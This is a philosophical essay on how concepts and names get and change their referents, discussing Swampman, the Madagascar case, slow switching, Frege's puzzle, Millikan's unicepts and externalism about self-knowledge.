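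According to Lalor, Millikan and Papineau reply that they are trying to discover what beliefs are, as chemists discovered what water is, rather than analysing the ordinary concept of a belief. They conclude that a strong intuition about an imaginary case doesn't refute them. This reply is fair but incomplete. Chemists could test samples of water, but teleosemanticists still have to show that history is part of what makes something a belief, and not just how beliefs come about.

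Millikan also argues that a thing can have content only if there is a difference between its working properly and its going wrong. Lalor illustrates this by imagining that a duplicate of him appears just as he has a heart attack. His own heart is failing to do what hearts evolved to do. The duplicate's "heart" has no such history, so there is nothing it is supposed to do. In the same way, nothing in Swampman's head is supposed to represent one thing rather than another.

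Neander argues that the duplicate, Swampman, would not quickly acquire thoughts by learning, because learning depends on perceptual systems that already have evolved functions. She says he can only "replica-learn" and ends up with replica-beliefs and replica-desires.

In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan adds that there are no swampmen. She argues that rational behaviour is so complicated that whenever we meet it, we can infer that natural selection, or something it produced, was responsible. If we knew that a creature had behaved rationally by accident, we would be foolish to expect it to continue. That is right about any creature we might actually find. But the creature in the thought experiment is an exact duplicate by stipulation, and anyone who knew this could safely predict that the duplicate would keep looking for blowholes.

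The intuition that the duplicate has thoughts is therefore hard to dismiss, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that stored information helps determine reference. Bing's memories of Tweedledee match Bang's memories of Tweedledum, so the information in a duplicate of Bing would fit both men equally well. The duplicate has never met either man, so even if he is thinking, nothing about him makes his thought about one rather than the other. Lalor notes that the intuition also weakens when we change the duplicate's surroundings. If Swampman appeared on a planet with no oxygen and none of the kinds of thing found on Earth, even people who share the intuition would hesitate to say what he was thinking about.

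Lalor proposes a compromise in which Swampman acquires content almost at once. Suppose Swampman appears just as the man he duplicates is about to shoo away a fly, and a moment later both start to wave a hand. If there is a fly near Swampman too, he keeps waving and follows it with his eyes. His state now persists because it matches something around him, and Lalor thinks this is enough history for the state to be about the fly, though before then it was about nothing. If someone moved Swampman to a different planet every instant, so that he never finished looking at anything, his states would never acquire content.

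This preserves the idea that content needs a history, although many teleosemanticists would say that one wave of the hand is not enough to give a state a function. It also gives Joan's duplicate much less content than she intuitively seems to have. She might be thinking about the flies and the mud within seconds, but she couldn't think about whales until she had come across some or talked to people who already had a word for them.

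## When the referent does change

Externalists think that Joan could replace nearly everything she believed about whales and still be thinking about them. But they can also allow a concept's referent to change. After people acquire a concept, they keep encountering things, learning and passing on words, and on most externalist views enough of this new history can outweigh the old and change the referent.

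### Madagascar

The best-known example comes from Gareth Evans's "The Causal Theory of Names" (1973). "Madagascar", or an earlier form of the name, once referred to part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood a report from sailors, and Europeans came to use the name for the large island off the coast. In the slightly simplified version in Michaelson's *The Vagaries of Reference* (2022), Polo meant to use the name as the sailors did, but he believed that it belonged to an island and said so in his *Travels*. Mapmakers then drew a large island and labelled it "Madagascar". Around 1500, the Portuguese captain Diogo Dias went off course and came upon an island roughly where the maps showed one. Michaelson supposes that Dias and his crew called it Madagascar at once. The real history is more complicated, but Burgess's *Madagascar revisited* (2014) also puts the decisive change in the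 sixteenth century.

Nobody in this story meant to change the name's referent. If a name refers to whatever lies at the start of the chain, as long as each speaker intends to keep the same referent, "Madagascar" should still refer to part of the mainland. Kripke could add that speakers must also succeed in keeping the referent. In *The Problem of Reference Change*, Noonan reports Michael Dummett's objection that the account would then be true but empty, because it would amount to saying that a name keeps its referent when people succeed in keeping it.

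Kripke replied that a speaker can have two conflicting intentions without noticing. Someone in Dias's position means to use the name as others have used it, and also means to talk about the island in front of him. Kripke thought that if a whole community gets into the habit of using the name for the island, this habit overrides the older intention. He admitted that his answer was vague, and he didn't say how strong the habit has to be.

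### The dominant source

Evans thought that the causal link that matters for reference is between a thing and the body of information people now associate with its name, not, as Kripke held, between an old naming ceremony and their use of the name. He agreed with descriptivists that this information fixes the referent, but he thought it did so through its source rather than through what it fits. *Evans*, a set of University of Washington course notes, illustrates why fit isn't enough. Tom believes that the oldest living European is Norwegian. That person is actually an Italian called Giuseppe, but it would be absurd to conclude that Tom believes Giuseppe is Norwegian, since Tom has no connection with him.

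Information under one name can come from several things, so Evans proposed that the name refers to the dominant source. He imagined an impostor who takes Napoleon's place. If the impostor took over while the original man was an unknown officer, and then rose to power, nearly everything we associate with the name comes from the impostor. The name therefore refers to him, and we should say that Napoleon once impersonated an unknown officer. If the impostor took over only at the end of Napoleon's career, we should say that someone impersonated Napoleon and that Napoleon did not fight at Waterloo.

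Evans's story about a young man nicknamed Turnip shows how the source can change gradually. Turnip leaves his village. Many years later a stranger settles nearby as a hermit, and the oldest villagers wrongly take him for Turnip. Younger villagers pick up the name from them. Suppose that when the hermit arrives, the villagers have 40 pieces of information stored under the name, all from the young man. Each year they forget two of these and add four from the hermit.

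| Years since the hermit arrived | Pieces from the young man | Pieces from the hermit | Hermit's share | Hermit's share if the young man's pieces count double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 30 | 20 | 40% | 25% |
| 10 | 20 | 40 | 67% | 50% |
| 15 | 10 | 60 | 86% | 75% |

If every piece of information counts equally, the hermit becomes the dominant source after six years and eight months. If the stories about the young man matter twice as much to the villagers, it takes ten years. False information counts the same as true information. If the hermit's odd habits lead people to believe he is a spy, that false belief still comes from him.

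For Evans, the dominant source depends on how people would react if they learned the facts, not on a count of the pieces of information. If the younger villagers would say "then that man isn't Turnip after all", the name still refers to the one who left. Noonan objects that this removes the difference between Evans's theory and descriptivism, because a descriptivist can also use these reactions to decide how much weight each description gets. The dominant source would then have to be whatever fits the dominant descriptions, since people's reactions can't favor two different referents at once. Evans could avoid this by measuring dominance by causal contribution alone, but he would then have to explain the weights in the last column of the table without appealing to what the villagers would say.

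### Repeated grounding

Michael Devitt keeps more of Kripke's theory. He uses "grounding" for the link that forms when someone perceives a thing. In *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names*, Devitt (2025) emphasises that people usually ground a name in its bearer many times. Friends who see Aristotle and use his name ground it again, and everybody else borrows the name from people like them. A name changes its referent when the pattern of groundings changes. Evans also imagined a hospital that accidentally swaps two babies just after their mothers have named them. The name "Jack" then has one grounding in the baby the mother gave it to and soon has thousands in the boy she takes home.

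A single odd use of a name doesn't change its referent. In one of Devitt's examples, a journalist watches General Westmoreland at his desk during the Vietnam War and remarks, "Napoleon is inventing his body count". The journalist has Westmoreland in mind, but the name still refers to Napoleon. The referent would change only if people made a practice of using the name to express thoughts grounded in the new thing.

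Stored information has a limited role in this theory. In *Semantics and the Ambiguity of Proper Names* (1976), Devitt was willing to say that a person's ability to refer to something by a name is simply a set of beliefs. But those beliefs matter because of what they are causally based on, regardless of what they are true of.

Michaelson objects that Devitt has introduced a voting scheme as complicated as the cluster theorist's. We need to know how much to discount old uses of the name, and how much extra weight to give uses by people who can see the thing. If old uses keep most of their weight, Dias and his crew could have lived on the island for months and still been saying false things about the mainland whenever they used the name.

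Michaelson proposes instead that later events help determine what someone referred to. Louis Armstrong's improvised singing on *Heebie Jeebies* was the first instance of scat because other musicians went on to sing that way. Similarly, Dias's first use of "Madagascar" on seeing the island started a new practice because people went on to use the name for the island. Michaelson prefers to say that this use also belonged to the old practice, so it had a referent relative to each practice. On this account, the change had a definite beginning, but nobody on the ship could have recognised it. He leaves open when the old practice ended.

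Bianchi (2020), in *Reference and Causal Chains*, thinks Devitt has combined two incompatible theories. Kripke traced a name's reference through earlier uses of the name, while Keith Donnellan held that a name refers on each occasion to whatever the speaker has in mind. On Donnellan's view, Dias could have referred to the island as soon as he saw it, without a new pattern building up first. This seems right about what Dias was thinking of, but it doesn't explain what the name meant to a reader in Lisbon who had only seen a map.

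### A traveller who doesn't know she has moved

The Madagascar case is about a public name, but philosophers have also asked how the referent of one person's concept might change, using Twin Earth, where a different liquid, XYZ, fills the lakes. Suppose somebody moves Anna there in her sleep, and she never finds out. When she wakes up and thinks "there is water in this glass", most philosophers would say she is still thinking of H₂O and is wrong. After many years of drinking, washing in and talking about XYZ, she seems to be thinking of XYZ. Philosophers call this process slow switching, and Michaelson, following Burge's 1988 paper, treats it as the standard view that the change takes quite some time.

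It is less clear what happens to Anna's old concept. XYZ may replace H₂O as its referent. If so, her belief that she learned to swim in water was true when she formed it but has become false, even though she has forgotten nothing. Philosophers have drawn further consequences for memory and self-knowledge.

Anna might instead come to have two concepts, one of each liquid. Her belief about learning to swim would then be about H₂O and her belief about this morning's glass about XYZ, so both could be true. But something has to determine which concept she is using. Devitt gives the example of two German socialists called Liebknecht, a father and son. A person who knows of both men normally stores her beliefs about them separately, and which man she refers to depends on which set of beliefs she is drawing on. Anna doesn't separate her beliefs about the two liquids in this way, and would readily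 infer that the liquid in her glass is the liquid she learned to swim in.

According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on *Beyond Concepts*, Millikan holds that Anna has a single unicept that has become equivocal between the two liquids. This fits the way Anna stores and uses the information better than the view that she has two concepts. It also allows for gradual change, since what she learned on Earth may come to play a smaller part in her thinking. But a simple mistake is as hard to tell from an equivocal concept here as it was with Joan. Anna's first glass of XYZ presumably gives her a false belief about water, while her ten-thousandth adds to a concept that is already equivocal. Millikan suggests asking which liquid is primarily responsible for Anna's information, but this doesn't determine how many glasses it takes for the concept to become equivocal.

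### How a function can change

Functions can change too. The forelimbs of penguins' ancestors evolved for flight, but a penguin's flippers no longer have that function. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore proposed in the 1990s that a trait's function depends on recent selection (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). On this "modern history" view, selection for a trait can continue long after every member of a species has it, by removing harmful new mutations.

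Suppose the eagles that hunt a population of vervet monkeys die out, and a large owl begins to hunt the same monkeys from the air. The monkeys still give their eagle call and look up. The call's recent history at first consists of escapes from eagles, but after enough generations it consists of escapes from owls, and the call then represents owls. Karen Neander and Alex Rosenberg suggest dividing a trait's lineage at the points where selection for a particular effect starts and stops. This locates the change within the lineage but doesn't give it an exact date, because selection consists of differences in survival and reproduction across a population, and no single monkey's escape starts it.

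Learning could also change what Joan's tracker is for within her lifetime, as in the earlier example of the aquarium that held only whale sharks. How quickly this happens depends on how recent a success must be to count, which the theory doesn't specify. The period could be weeks for something she does every day. Rarely used concepts pose a difficulty. If Joan spends twenty years inland without thinking about whales, nothing has recently selected her tracker for anything. Peter Schwartz suggested that a trait can keep its function for a time without active selection, provided it is still useful. Joan's concept might be preserved in the same way if it would still help her on a visit to the coast.

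Millikan's theory doesn't settle whether origins or recent successes matter more. The Notre Dame review quotes her 2017 definition of proper functions as effects of devices that "continue to be duplicated or reproduced because they are producing these effects", which suggests that recent history matters more. But a duckling's tracker gets its function from the duckling's imprinting on Samantha. If the duckling then follows another duck for a month, only the tracker's recent history changes.

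### Scientific theories and their words

In the early 1960s, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend introduced the idea of incommensurability, that scientists with different theories are talking about different things. *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (Norton, 2017) collects the main passages. Kuhn held that "mass" in Newton's physics and "mass" in Einstein's have different physical referents, because Newtonian mass is conserved and Einsteinian mass can be converted into energy. He also thought that when people called Copernicus mad for saying that the earth moved, part of what they meant by "earth" was something that stays still.

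Feyerabend's example was temperature. In the older theory of heat, heat never flows by itself from a cold body to a hot one, but it can in the theory that explains heat by the motion of molecules, although this is extremely unlikely on an everyday scale. Because no quantity in the newer theory obeys the older law exactly, Feyerabend concluded that the two theories have different concepts of temperature.

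This follows only if the laws that scientists accept determine what their words mean. Even then, it would be odd to say that the older scientists had been talking about a different quantity. If "temperature" referred to whatever obeyed the strict law, and nothing does, the word referred to nothing. A causal theorist can say that the word always referred to the property that affected the older scientists' thermometers, and that they were slightly wrong about how that property behaves.

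Kuhn later put his claim more carefully in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, where he calls two theories incommensurable when no single language can fully express both. A historian can still learn the older language, much as people learn a foreign one. For example, the word that translators of Aristotle render as "motion" covered every change with two end points, not just changes of place. Like Block, Kuhn notes that students have to learn words such as "force" and "mass" together, and he adds that they learn Newton's laws at the same time. He thinks scientists rename things in groups during a scientific revolution, so a word has a fixed referent only between revolutions.

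Aristotle's word did apply to more than ours does. But Kuhn accepts that people can use different criteria and still pick out the same things, just as people using maps with different coordinates can all find Chicago. So a change in the criteria for "mass" doesn't by itself show that the referent changed. *Reference Change of Natural Kind Terms* similarly concludes that the referents of words for kinds can change, but that nobody has conclusively shown that changes of theory change them.

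Norton argues that whether correcting a theory changes a word's referent depends on how closely the possible referents are packed together. If the coins in a bag weigh about five grams each and 51 grams in all, there are ten coins, because the number of coins must be whole. Possible referents are often spaced out like this, so a word can keep its referent even though its users have made mistakes. If there were a slightly different possible referent for every slight difference in theory, almost any correction could change the referent.

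Newtonian "mass" had at least two close candidates for its referent. Proper mass is the mass a body has at rest, and relativistic mass increases with the body's speed. A body with a proper mass of four kilograms, moving past us at six tenths of the speed of light, has a relativistic mass of five kilograms. Hartry Field argued in 1973 that nothing about how Newtonians used the word determined which of the two it referred to.

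| What Newtonians believed about mass | True of proper mass? | True of relativistic mass? |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum is mass times velocity | No, four kilograms gives too small a momentum | Yes, five kilograms gives the right momentum |
| A body's mass is the same for every observer | Yes, it is four kilograms for all of them | No, it is four kilograms for someone moving with the body and five for us |

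Both beliefs were central to Newton's physics, and each fits a different quantity. Causes also do little to determine which quantity the word referred to, because the two were almost exactly equal at the speeds Newtonians could study. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Field concluded the word partially referred to both. A Newtonian sentence about mass is then true if it is true of both quantities, false if it is false of both, and neither true nor false otherwise. So we can say, without deciding which mass they meant, that Newtonians knew a great deal about mass.

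On this view, the word's referent changed from indefinite to definite when physicists distinguished the two quantities. Such cases may be rare. Papineau (1996) argues in *Theory-Dependent Terms* that there is often no precise answer to which assumptions define a scientific term, but that the term's referent is normally determined anyway.

Millikan describes "weight" before Newton similarly. A heavy stone is hard to lift because of the earth's pull, and hard to set moving along ice because of its mass. On the earth's surface the pull is almost exactly proportional to the mass, so people could store both sorts of information together and rarely go wrong. On the moon the stone would be about six times easier to lift but no easier to set moving. Millikan calls the old concept equivocal, which implies that it performed its function badly. Field was mainly concerned with which sentences were true.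 Burnston (2009), in *Teleosemantics, Externalism, and the Content of Theoretical Concepts*, doubts that functions can settle what scientific concepts are about. He argues that Millikan's theory does not determine whether such a concept refers directly to a thing or to whatever fits a description.

Eighteenth-century chemists thought that things gave off a substance called phlogiston when they burned. Since there is no such substance, "phlogiston" seems to refer to nothing. But Joseph Priestley also wrote of "dephlogisticated air", by which he meant air without phlogiston. He described how it felt to breathe some, and the gas he breathed was oxygen. Philip Kitcher proposed that different uses of such an expression can get their referents in different ways. Priestley referred to oxygen when he meant the gas in his apparatus, but to nothing when he meant whatever is left after phlogiston is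 removed from air.

This explains how Priestley could make real discoveries in the terms of a false theory. But he probably had both things in mind most of the time, and would have seen no difference between them. If we assign oxygen as the referent whenever that makes his statement true, we are no longer explaining his success by what he referred to. A causal theory on its own has the opposite problem, because if "phlogiston" refers to whatever was responsible for burning, it refers to oxygen, and the chemists who gave up phlogiston were wrong to say that it didn't exist. Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, combines causes with descriptions because purely causal theories make reference too easy and purely descriptive ones make it too hard to keep a referent when theories change.

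### One case compared

Suppose Joan learns "whale" at six from a picture book about whales, and her family then moves to a remote island. Every week for the next twenty years, they watch whale sharks from a boat and call them whales. She never sees a whale, and nobody corrects her belief that whales have gills.

| View | What "whale" refers to when Joan is 26 | Which fact would decide | Is there a sharp point of change? |
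|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster theory | Whale sharks, as it did when she was six | Which animals best fit her beliefs | There was no change |
| Kripke | Whales, unless the family's habit has overridden the older use | Which of their intentions governs how they use the word together | No |
| Evans | Probably whale sharks | How the family would react to learning the facts | Only if we give each piece of information an exact weight |
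| Devitt | Probably whale sharks on the island, and whales elsewhere | Which animals people have grounded the word in, and how often | Only if we give each grounding an exact weight |
| Michaelson | Whales in the old practice, and whale sharks in any new one | Whether islanders go on using the word for whale sharks | The new practice has a beginning, visible only afterwards |
| Millikan | Whale sharks, or equivocally both | Which animals are mainly responsible for her information and ways of recognising them | No |
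| Modern-history functions | Whale sharks | Which successes have recently kept her tracker in use | No |

On most of these views, Joan's word is now about whale sharks, but for different reasons, and small changes to the story would lead to different answers. If Joan had learned that whales breathe air and had gone on taking the animals around the boat for whales, a cluster theorist could say her word was now about whales, even though her groundings would be the same as before. If she had also spent every winter reading books about real whales, Evans and Millikan would have much more reason to say she was still thinking about whales, at least in part.

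A visiting biologist might tell Joan that the animals around the boat are whale sharks, not whales. She could reply that she has never seen a whale after all, or that these animals are what she has always meant by "whale". Evans would take her answer as the best guide to what the word referred to before the visit. Millikan would treat it as weaker evidence, because Joan can be wrong about what she has been tracking.

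## What stable reference leaves unexplained

Suppose that Joan never moved to an island, and that her concept was about whales from the age of six. In that case, her early belief that whales have gills was false, and her later belief contradicted it. But Joan corrects a mistake only if she takes the two beliefs to be about the same animals, and a shared referent doesn't guarantee that she will. She might have thought that the whales in her school textbook were different animals from the ones in her old picture book, and stored what she learned about them separately. She could then have gone on believing that one kind had gills and the other did not. Her beliefs would have contradicted each other, but she would have seen no reason to give up either one.

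### Frege's puzzle

Frege gave the best-known version of this problem. "Hesperus" names the evening star and "Phosphorus" names the morning star, and both are the planet Venus. An ancient astronomer who didn't know this could learn where Hesperus sets and where Phosphorus rises, and never combine the two facts to work out one planet's path. He would accept "Hesperus is Hesperus" without looking at the sky, but he would learn something from "Hesperus is Phosphorus." If a name contributed only its referent to a thought, the two sentences would express the same thought.

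Frege concluded that names have senses as well as referents. A sense, or mode of presentation, is a way of presenting the referent. As Millikan explains in *Images of Identity*, senses also had to meet several other requirements. A speaker and a hearer who understood each other had to grasp the same sense. Each sense had to have the same referent every time, and a rational person had to be able to tell whether two of her thoughts had the same sense.

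Millikan doubts that anything could do all this. Suppose a mode of presentation is a way of recognising something. You may know hundreds of ways to recognise your husband, and a long look at his face in daylight may never fail. If so, that is only because nobody else happens to have his face, which you can't establish by reflection. So you can't tell by reflection whether a way of recognising something will always pick out the same thing.

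Modes of presentation are also hard to count. Evans held that someone who keeps track of a thing goes on thinking of it in the same way. Millikan imagines that you meet Kate at a party and follow her with your eyes. You glance away, lose sight of her behind a large man, hear her voice from the next room and recognise her in the street the next day. Millikan asks when you stopped keeping track of her. If you never did, then on Evans's view you have had only one way of thinking of Kate, however much you have learned about her.

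A follower of Frege could answer that a distinction can be real without having a sharp boundary. It may be impossible to say how many ways you have of thinking of Kate, but the astronomer clearly has two ways of thinking of Venus. Millikan agrees that he has two of something, but on her view they are redundant unicepts, each collecting information about the same planet. Her account explains why he doesn't combine what he knows, and it doesn't require other people to share his two ways of thinking.

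We still need a way to describe people like the astronomer. When we say that Jim doesn't know that Cary Grant is Archie Leach (the actor's original name), we don't mean that Jim doubts that a man is himself. According to Papineau and Shea, Millikan thinks that in such cases we refer loosely to parts of the person's conception, or to a name he recognises. They reply that we often rely on shared conventions too. Most people who use "Cary Grant" associate it with a film star in Los Angeles, and those who use "Archie Leach" associate it with a poor boy from Bristol who performed in a circus, so we can understand the remark about Jim without knowing anything special about him. They add that Millikan can accept this, because a widely shared conception doesn't have to fix the referent.

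### Repeating a thought without recognising anything

Millikan argues against "the repetition view of reidentifying", which holds that people recognise a thing again when they respond to it in the same way as before, for example by applying the same mental word. Her example is Zak, a philosophy professor who has lost some of his memory after a stroke. He sees the same doctor every day, and each morning he reads the doctor's name tag and says "Hello, Dr. Helm", but he never remembers that they have met. Even if exactly the same representation occurs in his mind each time, he doesn't recognise Dr. Helm as someone he has seen before.

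On Millikan's account, to recognise that two thoughts are about the same thing is to be disposed to use them together in reasoning, learning or acting. Zak can't combine what he learned about Dr. Helm on Monday with what he learns on Tuesday, just as the hungry person couldn't connect the yogurt in the fridge with the fact that yogurt is good to eat.

Something in the mind must mark which thoughts to use together, and it could do so in many ways. Peter Strawson pictured a person's knowledge as a map on which each thing has one dot, with lines leading from the dot to everything the person believes about it. The mind might instead use the same mental word each time, or nerve cells might fire in step when they respond to the same object. Researchers have found such synchrony in the visual systems of cats and monkeys, but Millikan warns that it may be only a by-product of seeing. Black clouds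 carry the information that it will rain, but nothing in the sky uses that information. Likewise, synchrony marks sameness only if the brain uses it to decide which pieces of information to combine.

### Identity statements that merge concepts

In Strawson's picture, someone who learns that Hesperus is Phosphorus erases one of the two dots for Venus on her mental map and moves its lines to the other, rather than adding a new line. Millikan argues that the result is the same whatever the mind uses to mark sameness. Even if it wrote a mental equals sign between two mental words, it would treat them as one word from then on. The person would have one unicept in place of two, and could use everything she knew about Venus together. She would learn nothing from "Hesperus is Hesperus" because there would be nothing to merge.

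If the identity statement is false, the merged concept is equivocal and hard to separate again. Suppose you have long believed that Cicero and Tully were the same man, and a historian tells you that they were not. You have one collection of beliefs, including that he was called "Cicero" and that he was called "Tully", and nothing in it shows which of the other beliefs belong with which name. Millikan considers whether the mind might keep a log of its identifications, as a word processor does of recent commands, so that it could undo them. She rejects this as psychologically implausible, since you would need a record of every time you had recognised your mother.

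Papineau and Shea object that people often doubt identities they have accepted, and do so easily. Suppose I have believed for most of my life that Cary Grant is Archie Leach. Then I glimpse a magazine article and begin to wonder whether Clark Gable is Archie Leach instead. If I merged my concepts of Grant and Leach long ago, I no longer have the separate concept of Leach that this doubt requires. Papineau and Shea suggest four ways to repair Millikan's account.

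One possible explanation for how someone can have two concepts of the same thing is that the mind thinks about it in separate systems that it can't fully merge. A person might have a visual concept of a circle and a theoretical concept of it as the set of points at an equal distance from a centre, and pass information between the two without combining them. This is plausible for circles, but people learn about both Grant and Leach by reading and hearing about them, so it is unclear what would keep those two concepts apart.

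Another possibility is that we know other people have separate concepts of Grant and Leach, and we wonder whether we would be better off with separate concepts too. Every such doubt would then be a thought about our own concepts. Papineau and Shea admit that this may be unattractive, but they don't find it entirely implausible.

They also suggest that some identity statements contain descriptions. When I ask whether Jim is the man who robbed the grocery store, I am only wondering whether Jim robbed the store, so I don't need a second concept of him.

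Finally, we may rarely accept an identity completely. The brain could treat two representations as the same for some purposes and keep them apart for others. This explains all the examples, but as Papineau and Shea note, it makes Millikan's theory less interesting, because people would seldom merge their concepts fully.

The suggestion about descriptions explains more than they use it to explain. Merging two concepts doesn't merge the public names, so I can still remember that people say Cary Grant was once called "Archie Leach". The magazine article can make me doubt this, and I can wonder whether the boy with that name grew up to be Clark Gable. It is harder to decide which of my beliefs about Grant came from stories about Leach, as Millikan predicts. She thinks I would have to guess from what fits together, for example by assigning the circus to Leach and the films to Grant.

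### What makes thoughts count as about the same thing

A person cannot rely on an explicit identity belief every time she combines two thoughts. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on *Beyond Concepts* gives the example of someone who sees a lion out of its cage, hears it roar angrily, and concludes that an angry lion is loose. If she also needed to believe that the lion she saw is the lion she heard, she would have to recognise that "the lion she saw" in this belief is the lion of her first thought. That would require another identity belief, and so on without end. At some point her mind must treat two thoughts as being about the same thing without a further belief that they are.

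Philosophers disagree about what this treatment consists in. The simplest answer is that she uses the same concept twice. *Thought coordination as concept identity*, a 2026 conference abstract, defends this answer against relationism, which it associates with Kit Fine, Richard Kimberly Heck, Rachel Goodman and Aidan Gray. Relationists hold that two thoughts go together because of how they are connected, not because they share a concept or a physical form. For Goodman and Gray, the connection consists of processes that carry information from one thought to the other. Similarly, two letters can belong to one correspondence because one answers the other, even if they differ in handwriting, paper and language.

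The abstract accepts that reflection can't settle the matter, since a mind could represent two things as the same without using the same representation for both. But it argues that a well-designed mind probably would use the same one, because mental processes can always detect when a representation recurs and exploit that. It also cites experimental evidence from concept cells, which are neurons that respond to a particular person or thing in many forms, such as a picture or a written name. In 2024, Dijksterhuis and colleagues reported that when people read a pronoun, it reactivated the same cells as the noun it referred back to, which concept identity predicts and relationism doesn't.

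That is some evidence for concept identity, but a relationist could say that the brain first connects the pronoun with the noun, and that this causes it to reactivate the cells. Millikan's warning about synchrony also applies, because we would need to know whether the brain uses the reactivation to combine information. The experiment also concerned links within a short stretch of text, whereas Joan has to connect thoughts that are years apart. Zak's case suggests that repeating the same representation isn't enough over such periods unless it also gives the person access to what she stored earlier.

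Schroeter and Schroeter start from how sameness of reference seems to the thinker. You see a photograph of Emmanuel Macron, remember that he is France's youngest head of state since Napoleon, and wonder whether he is the shorter of the two. It seems obvious throughout that you are thinking of one man, you can't coherently doubt it while thinking, and no evidence could make it more certain. By contrast, if you come to believe that a boy called Emmanuel whom you knew at school is now the president, you can still imagine being wrong, however strong your evidence.

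In their view, this appearance links a person's thoughts to one another at a given time, to her earlier thoughts through memory, and to other people's thoughts through a shared language. They call the resulting chain a representational tradition. We begin by presuming that everyone in it has been thinking about the same thing. To find out what that thing is, we ask which interests have kept the tradition going and which referent best serves them. For example, people have used the term "free will" partly to explain actions by their causes and partly to assign praise and blame. Which of these interests matters more may affect which actions count as free. If no single referent suits the whole tradition, as with "Madagascar", we divide it.

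The Schroeters call concepts regulative ideals, meaning standards that thinkers should try to meet even if they don't yet do so. They give the example of Peter, who once saw the singer Pavarotti floating in Lake Taupo, New Zealand. Someone later moves Peter to Twin Earth without his knowledge, and he lives there for many years. One day he sees Twin Pavarotti floating in a hotel pool, remembers the lake, and concludes that Pavarotti is floating again. The Schroeters compare their interpretation with those of Simon Prosser and Recanati.

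| Interpretation | Whom Peter's old memory is now about | Is the memory still true? | Is his reasoning valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosser | Twin Pavarotti | No | Yes |
| Recanati | Neither man definitely | No | Yes, but "Pavarotti" fails to refer |
| Schroeter and Schroeter | Pavarotti | Yes | No, because he treats two concepts as one |

Prosser and Recanati preserve the idea that a rational person can tell whether she is using the same concept twice in one piece of reasoning. The Schroeters object that, on this view, Peter loses a well-supported true belief merely because someone moved him. They would rather say that he has made a blameless logical mistake. When he learns of the move, he should keep his memories of the lake and store them separately from what he has learned on Twin Earth.

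This is good advice, but Peter could follow it even if his concept had no definite referent. Millikan would presumably call his unicept equivocal and also tell him to divide it. Peter could do this fairly easily, since he remembers which events happened in New Zealand. The Schroeters accept that accounts like Recanati's may be better at explaining why Peter reasons as he does. Their own account is about how he ought to correct himself. On that account, Joan should likewise treat her childhood belief about gills as a mistake about whales, even if she had stored it separately from what she learned at school.

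### Can a person know what she is thinking about?

Peter can't discover by reflection that he has two concepts of Pavarotti. Paul Boghossian raised a more general worry in *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989). People usually seem to know what they are thinking without consulting evidence. But if a thought's content depends on its relations to things outside the thinker, it is hard to see how she could discover that content by introspection, which doesn't reveal those relations.

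Boghossian didn't think this quick argument was enough. Someone can know by looking that he has a dime in his hand, even if he couldn't distinguish it from every possible counterfeit. In ordinary life, nobody has to rule out counterfeits or Twin Earth. So Boghossian turned to a thinker for whom Twin Earth is a real possibility, because she has moved between it and Earth without knowing it. Anna, who drinks XYZ in the earlier example, is in this position.

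Burge argued in 1988 that such a person still knows her present thoughts. Suppose Anna thinks "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet". To think this, she must think that water is wet, so her judgement makes itself true. If her word "water" now refers to XYZ, it does so in both parts of the judgement. But this argument covers only what she is thinking at that moment, as Bernecker (2025) notes in *Remembering Memory*. It doesn't explain how she knows what she thought last year.

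Boghossian's objection concerns exactly this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) sets it out in steps, which for Anna are:

1. If Anna has forgotten nothing, she still knows whatever she knew before she moved.
2. She has forgotten nothing.
3. She doesn't now know that she used to have thoughts about H₂O.
4. So she didn't know it at the time.

Boghossian presented the argument as a paradox and didn't accept its conclusion that we are ignorant of our own minds. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on *Content and Justification*, his collected papers, he still believed that nobody had explained how externalists could avoid the paradox.

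Anthony Brueckner rejects the first step, because people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. A driver may know there is a barn nearby and then enter an area full of fake barn fronts. She still believes there is a barn nearby, but she may no longer know it. Moving to Twin Earth could undermine Anna's knowledge in a similar way.

Burge rejects the third step. He holds that memory normally preserves the content of earlier thoughts, so when Anna remembers learning to swim in water, her memory is still about H₂O. She can't tell this memory apart from one about XYZ, but Burge thinks she can still know what she thought. Krista Lawlor's *Memory, anaphora, and content preservation* proposes that a remembered thought could take its content from the original thought, much as a pronoun takes its referent from an earlier noun. She is answering David Christensen and Hilary Kornblith, who object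 to Burge that people reconstruct their memories.

Peter Ludlow once argued that memory isn't supposed to preserve content. If Anna learned on Earth that people can drown in water, it is useful for her to remember on Twin Earth that people can drown in XYZ. That is true of practical lessons, but it causes a problem when people remember their own opinions. Suppose that on the island Joan's concept of whales came to be about whale sharks. At 26 she recalls that she believed at six that whales had gills. If the content of her memory changed along with her concept, she is now remembering a belief about whale sharks, which do have gills, so she no longer remembers her childhood mistake. Burge's view avoids this result, which makes it the better choice for anyone who thinks people can remember having been wrong.

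It may not always be clear which content a memory has. On Twin Earth, Anna might say that she now drinks only water, but that years ago she drank water with gin in it. She seems to be talking about one liquid. We could argue that it must be XYZ, since that is what she drinks now, or H₂O, since that is what she remembers drinking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* reports that Jane Heal finds neither argument clearly better. In *Slow switching and the psychology of memory*, Jay Richardson complains that everyone in this debate has overlooked scientific work on memory, which he uses to defend externalism.

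Millikan gives up the assumption that makes Boghossian's conclusion troubling. *On Unclear and Indistinct Ideas* (1994) treats knowing what one is thinking of as a kind of know-how, which, like other abilities, comes in degrees and can fail. In *Images of Identity*, Millikan imagines a bather who thinks a single minnow has nibbled first her toe and then her ankle, when there were two. On Evans's view, the bather has no thought about any minnow, because she has failed to keep track of one. Millikan thinks the bather can keep track of things like minnows and has only slipped up this time. Her thought is about both minnows as if they were one, and if she confused enough of them, she would no longer be thinking of any particular minnow.

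On this view, a mistaken identification can make the thought itself less clear, as well as producing a false belief. People therefore have to work at keeping their concepts clear, and Millikan holds that this takes much more than reflection. Her lecture *How We Make Our Ideas Clear* calls for an account of how experience supports our concepts before any account of how it supports our judgements.

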